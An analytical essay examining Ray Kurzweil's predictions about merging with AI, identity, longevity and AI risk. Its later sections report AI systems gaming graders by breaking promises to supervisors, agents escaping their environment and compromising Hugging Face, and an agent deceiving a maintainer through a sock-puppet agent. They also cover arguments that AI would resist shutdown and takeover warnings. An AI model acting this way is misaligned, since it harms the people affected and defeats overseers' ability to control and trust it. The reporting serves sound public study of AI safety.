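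He told la Repubblica that Neuralink aims to use nanobots in the 2030s, but the company's announced devices all use electrode threads that a robot inserts surgically. The nearest thing to his nanobots comes from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT, which reported in 2025 that it had attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the bloodstream of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with near-infrared light to stimulate nearby neurons. This shows that tiny electronics can reach the brain without surgery. But the devices could not record from neurons or exchange data with a computer, and the merger would require them to do both throughout the neocortex.

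A more modest version of the merger could come much sooner. Kurzweil often compares merging with AI to having a smartphone inside the brain, where a person wonders about something and the answer appears. That requires sending a question out and getting an answer back, perhaps at the speed of speech, and the best implants can already do the sending, though slowly. Adding working neocortex is far harder, because the brain and the cloud would have to continuously exchange the signals of huge numbers of neurons. Progress on the smartphone version would be weak evidence of when the added neocortex will arrive.

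### Would the merged person still be you?

If most of a person's thinking moves to the cloud, the person who benefits may not be the one who signed up for it. Kurzweil explores this with two thought experiments in *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an excerpt from *How to Create a Mind*. In the first, somebody scans your brain while you sleep and builds a copy, You 2, with all your memories. You would hardly let them dispose of you in the morning because the copy exists, so he concludes that You 2 is someone else. In the second, surgeons replace a small part of your brain with a device that does the same job, then another part, until nothing biological remains. You don't seem to become a different person at any stage, so he concludes that you survive.

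He recognises the difficulty that both procedures end with the same thing, a nonbiological system with your pattern of connections. In an essay for Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he had drawn the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that the copy is not him, and that gradual replacement must be the end of him too, because it leaves the equivalent of the copy and no original. But the body constantly replaces its own molecules, so he wondered whether someone else was already taking his place from moment to moment. He left the puzzle unsolved, and included the essay in *celebrating* (2020), a selection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*.

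By 2012 he was treating the body's natural turnover as the solution. He argued that people survive the renewal of their bodies, so a person must be a continuous pattern, like the shape of flowing water, and adding electronic parts would only extend that renewal. He overstates the turnover, since neurons keep most of their DNA for life and some of their proteins last for months or years. A bigger weakness is that cells replace molecules with others of the same kind, so surviving that process doesn't show that anyone would survive a change from cells to electronics.

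In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), published in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues against the idea that a person is a pattern. If having your pattern were enough to be you, you and a perfect copy would be the same person, even though there are plainly two of you. She suggests that survival may also require a continuous path through space and time, in which case you could not survive by having your brain scanned and the copy started up elsewhere. Kurzweil can accept this, because he already says that You 2 is someone else, and gradual replacement does follow a continuous path. But he then has to give up the claim that a person is only a pattern, since how the pattern came about also matters.

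Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends gradual replacement more carefully. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of a man's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. If no single operation turns the man, Dave, into someone else, the fully electronic person after 100 months is still Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that one small operation kills him, or that he dies gradually while everything seems normal to him. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that Dave survives.

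Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours or seconds. In the extreme case, surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which amounts to making You 2 and destroying the original. To accept gradual replacement and reject copying, Kurzweil has to explain why the intermediate stages matter. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply available to someone in this position, but Kurzweil says little about it beyond appealing to continuity.

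In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) consider a case closer to Kurzweil's plan. They imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells "Merge", a package that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially a brain, Merge kills the customer. If a person is a chain of connected memories and traits, the customer might survive, but drastic changes to memory or personality could still break the chain. They doubt any experiment could settle which theory is right, because a survivor and an impostor would both sincerely claim to be the original. They want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute, as drug companies disclose medical risks.

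They are more hopeful about testing whether chips can support consciousness. Schneider proposes asking patients whether they have lost part of their experience after surgeons replace brain tissue with a chip. The test would catch a faulty chip. But as Chalmers points out, a perfect functional replacement would leave behaviour unchanged, including what patients say about their experience, so a favourable report would be weaker evidence of consciousness than it seems.

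Kurzweil's merger is at first less drastic than Merge because it adds to the brain without replacing any of it. The question of identity returns when the biological brain dies. After a thousandfold expansion, that brain would supply only about 0.1 percent of the person's capacity, so losing it might matter little if the rest had taken on the person's memories and character. But a backup running while the person was alive would be another You 2, so by Kurzweil's own reasoning, running one after the person's death would not bring that person back.

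### Living long enough to merge

Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045. He expects people alive today to survive until the merger by reaching longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He claims that this progress already adds about four months a year for people who look after their health.

Ordinary statistics show a much smaller gain. Americans aged 65 could expect to live another 19.1 years in 2010 and another 19.7 in 2024, an increase of about two weeks a year. Kurzweil is talking about diligent people, not the average, but good habits mostly bring a one-off gain, which doesn't explain why a person's remaining life expectancy would keep growing by four months every year.

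He has also changed his dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024, he told the South by Southwest festival that diligent people would reach escape velocity by 2029. In his summary of the new book that year, he gave a range of 2029 to 2035.

He bases these dates on AI that can simulate the human body and test treatments on it a thousand times faster than clinical trials can. AI could well speed up the search for drugs. But researchers would need data from real people to check that a simulation predicts ageing correctly, and they would have to follow patients for a long time to learn whether a treatment adds twenty years to people's lives.

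## How does he treat the dangers of AI?

Kurzweil has long accepted that the technologies he predicts could be catastrophic, but he and the people who worry most disagree about what to do. That argument began in a hotel bar in 1998, when he told Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, about the future he expected and gave him part of a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy found it alarming and explained why in an April 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

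### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Joy singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ can spread, and a small group could make it without the rare materials that nuclear weapons need. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

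Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay that when he and Joy appeared together, he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangers were feasible. A Nobel laureate on one panel had dismissed self-replicating nanotechnology as a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that because progress was accelerating, it would take only 25 years. Those 25 years have passed, and nobody has built a nanorobot that can survive and copy itself in the wild.

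He rejected relinquishing whole fields for several reasons. It would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. Any company or country that gave up a technology would fall behind its competitors. Nanotechnology is also the end point of a trend towards smaller parts in almost every industry, so there is no single programme to cancel. And a ban would drive the work underground, leaving all the expertise with the least responsible people.

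He did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another example was a design in which nanobots have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure server instead of carrying them. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote a *New York Times* article together, arguing that scientists should not have published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

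The argument about driving work underground is weaker for the most advanced AI than for biology. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, which is much harder to hide than a small laboratory. But anyone who steals the finished model can copy it.

Kurzweil also took some comfort from how well people had contained computer viruses. Antivirus software and other defences had kept the damage to a small fraction of the benefits of computing, and he expected people to respond far more seriously to a threat that could kill. But those defences improved through thousands of outbreaks that everyone survived, so the precedent is much less reassuring for a threat that could be fatal the first time.

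### The "Peril" chapter

In "Peril", a chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil discusses nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. For the first three, he relies heavily on better defensive technology. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises his proposals. AI could make nuclear command systems less likely to mistake a faulty sensor for an attack. Laboratories could sequence a new virus in about a day and quickly design countermeasures. Defensive nanobots ("blue goo") could destroy nanobots that copy themselves out of control ("gray goo"), but only if the defensive ones were already in place around the world.

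Kurzweil adapted part of the chapter for *Time* as *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024). In it he recognises a problem with this approach, because an AI that can stop a nuclear attack could also help to carry one out.

He divides the dangers of AI itself into three kinds:

- Misuse: the system does what its operators want, and they want to harm people.
- Outer misalignment: the goal its programmers specify differs from what they really want.
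- Inner misalignment: the system learns to pursue something other than the goal they specified. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for reaching a coin, but it learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been there.

Kurzweil doubts that asking an AI to explain itself will be enough. He argues that even the best human player would not fully understand a superhuman Go program's explanation of its moves. He sees more promise in "eliciting latent knowledge", research on getting an AI to report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He also discusses having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, and "iterated amplification", in which people use weaker AIs to help them align stronger ones. He concludes that people will have help from AI in solving alignment.

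This is a change from 2005, when Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that "no purely technical strategy" against dangerous AI was workable, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quotes this in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* and replies that engineers could design the greater intelligence not to want to get around those measures. The methods in Kurzweil's 2024 book are closer to Hibbard's position.

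Hibbard mainly complained that Kurzweil described the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but those of AI only briefly. Kurzweil partly addresses this complaint in the "Peril" chapter of his 2024 book. But one otherwise favourable reviewer objected that he still didn't engage with the people who consider the danger grave, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. They argue that a very capable AI would have reason to gain power and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. Kurzweil would need to answer that argument to justify his optimism.

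He calls himself "cautiously optimistic" because he expects AI to strengthen people's defences as well as create new threats. He also recalls that when he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable.

### His positions on policy

In 2017 Kurzweil took part in the conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for developing AI safely. Under these principles, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, superintelligence should benefit all humanity, and countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Kurzweil still supports the principles, but he doubts that countries would give up such weapons while their enemies kept them. He also expects military powers to have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and warns that they could neglect alignment as a result.

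In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. Kurzweil did not sign it, and explained why in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023). He found the criterion too vague, thought that those who paused could fall far behind those who refused, and did not want to delay benefits in fields such as medicine and energy. He wanted a "more tailored" response to the safety concerns but did not describe one.

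Vagueness is the easiest of these problems to fix, and much easier than coordination. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses the amount of computing that went into training a model as one test of whether it needs extra scrutiny.

In 2024 he told la Repubblica that he worried about smaller language models that individuals or groups develop "without adequate controls", because malicious people could get hold of them. This worry is hard to reconcile with his hope, in the *Time* article, that the powers of AI will be "broadly distributed", since it is harder to control how a capable model is used when more people can run it. Honigmann (2024) called him "a master of all sciences except politics" in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review of the book.

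In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" (Deseret News, 2026). The signatories were addressing the coordination problem Kurzweil had raised in 2023, but he does not appear to have responded. In November 2026, he repeated his usual point that AI "did not come from Mars" and is a way for people to expand who they are (Fortune, 2026, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*).

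That point is part of a broader argument for optimism, which has four premises:

1. AI comes from people, so it will reflect their values.
2. People will merge with AI, so they will not have to compete with it.
3. Human institutions have reduced violence and can manage AI too.
4. Stopping would forfeit enormous benefits.

### Will AI reflect human values?

In 2001 Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to remain human because engineers would derive it from the design of the brain. They have not done so, but language models learn from human writing and pick up a good deal of human moral thinking from it, which gives his expectation some support. Human writing also contains plenty of deceit and cruelty, though, and developers then train their models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior a grader scores well.

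In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested what models learn from this. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

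| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leadership wanted something else. Because these versions had no safety training, we can't infer from this result how often a released model would do the same. But it shows that a model can be built by people, learn from their writing and still become less likely to follow their wishes as its training continues.

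Kurzweil also argues that companies have strong incentives to make AI beneficial because they must win customers at each step towards superintelligence. But customers, like graders, can reward only what they notice, so a system that hides its mistakes may sell better than one that admits them.

Hibbard objected to Kurzweil's 2005 claim that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". He asked, "But which of us?", and expected AI to serve the wealthy and powerful first. He pointed out that people also build and control nuclear weapons, and nobody takes that as a reason to leave them unregulated.

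### What protects people before the merger?

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level in 2029 and be connected to the brain in the 2030s, perhaps not until late in the decade. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to link brains to computers with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose. Oreskovic reports that the company was still doing pre-clinical work, including experiments on mice.

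People could therefore spend up to a decade alongside machines that are already their equals. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that a computer at the human level would "necessarily soar past it", since machines are faster and can share whatever one of them learns. He also wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and that the idea of people keeping a hand "on the plug" was an illusion. He was writing about unenhanced people, a group that includes everyone until the merger.

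When la Repubblica asked about the consequences of AI overtaking people, Kurzweil answered that "it won't be an overtaking", because AI is a tool people are building to extend their brains. But its makers' intentions don't rule out an overtaking if the AI learns other goals. In 2001 he had predicted that superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to biological people, and would need only a trivial part of their power to satisfy people. The ease of satisfying people does not explain why these intelligences would want to do it.

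His best answer for the period before people merge with AI, given in *Time*, is to make AI systems safe and aligned and to improve the institutions that govern them. But if that works, people are safe without merging, and if it fails, the merger comes too late to help.

Merging wouldn't remove the need for alignment either. In *Time* Kurzweil asks where human decision-making will be once most thinking is nonbiological, but he turns to making AI safe without answering. In 2001 he also warned that attackers could use software viruses to take over nanobots in people's brains, so connecting a brain to the cloud would create a new danger.

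### Can institutions manage it?

Violence has declined over the long run, but very unevenly. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more deaths from organised violence in 2022 than in any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The absence of nuclear war also does not prove that people had the danger under control. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to use his own judgement to decide that the alarm was false.

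The strongest evidence for Kurzweil's third premise is that the number of active nuclear warheads has fallen by about 85 percent since 1986. But much of that reduction came from treaties in which rivals accepted limits and inspected each other's weapons. If this history shows that institutions can manage AI, it also weakens his 2023 objection that countries could not coordinate a pause. AI may be harder to control by treaty, because software is easier to copy and hide than missiles. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thought that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

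### What would slowing down cost?

Kurzweil is right that delaying AI does harm. About 60 million people die each year. If we assume, very generously to his case, that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a six-month delay would mean about 30 million deaths, or roughly 0.4 percent of the people alive. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations. So AI's large benefits are a good argument against stopping forever, but a weak one against a short pause that made AI safer.

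Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects many of the same benefits as Kurzweil. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that the United States should pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

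The Trump administration takes Kurzweil's objection further. Its position, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is "We can't pause", because China won't. Yet companies can slow down on their own to some extent. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

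### Paul Christiano's warning

Not everyone who expects powerful AI soon shares Kurzweil's optimism. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That period ends at about the time Kurzweil expects human-level AI. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His figure is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, but Kurzweil gives no probability in *Time* to compare it with.

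Christiano also described a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that an agent posted malicious code to complete a challenge. It then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

Christiano helped to devise eliciting latent knowledge, AI debate and iterated amplification, the alignment methods Kurzweil prefers. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he now thinks no single approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He and Kurzweil both hope AI will help to solve the problem, but they differ on how much time there will be. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could become powerful enough within a year to overthrow a government. Kurzweil's sixteen years of gradual merging would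 give people far longer to find and correct their mistakes.
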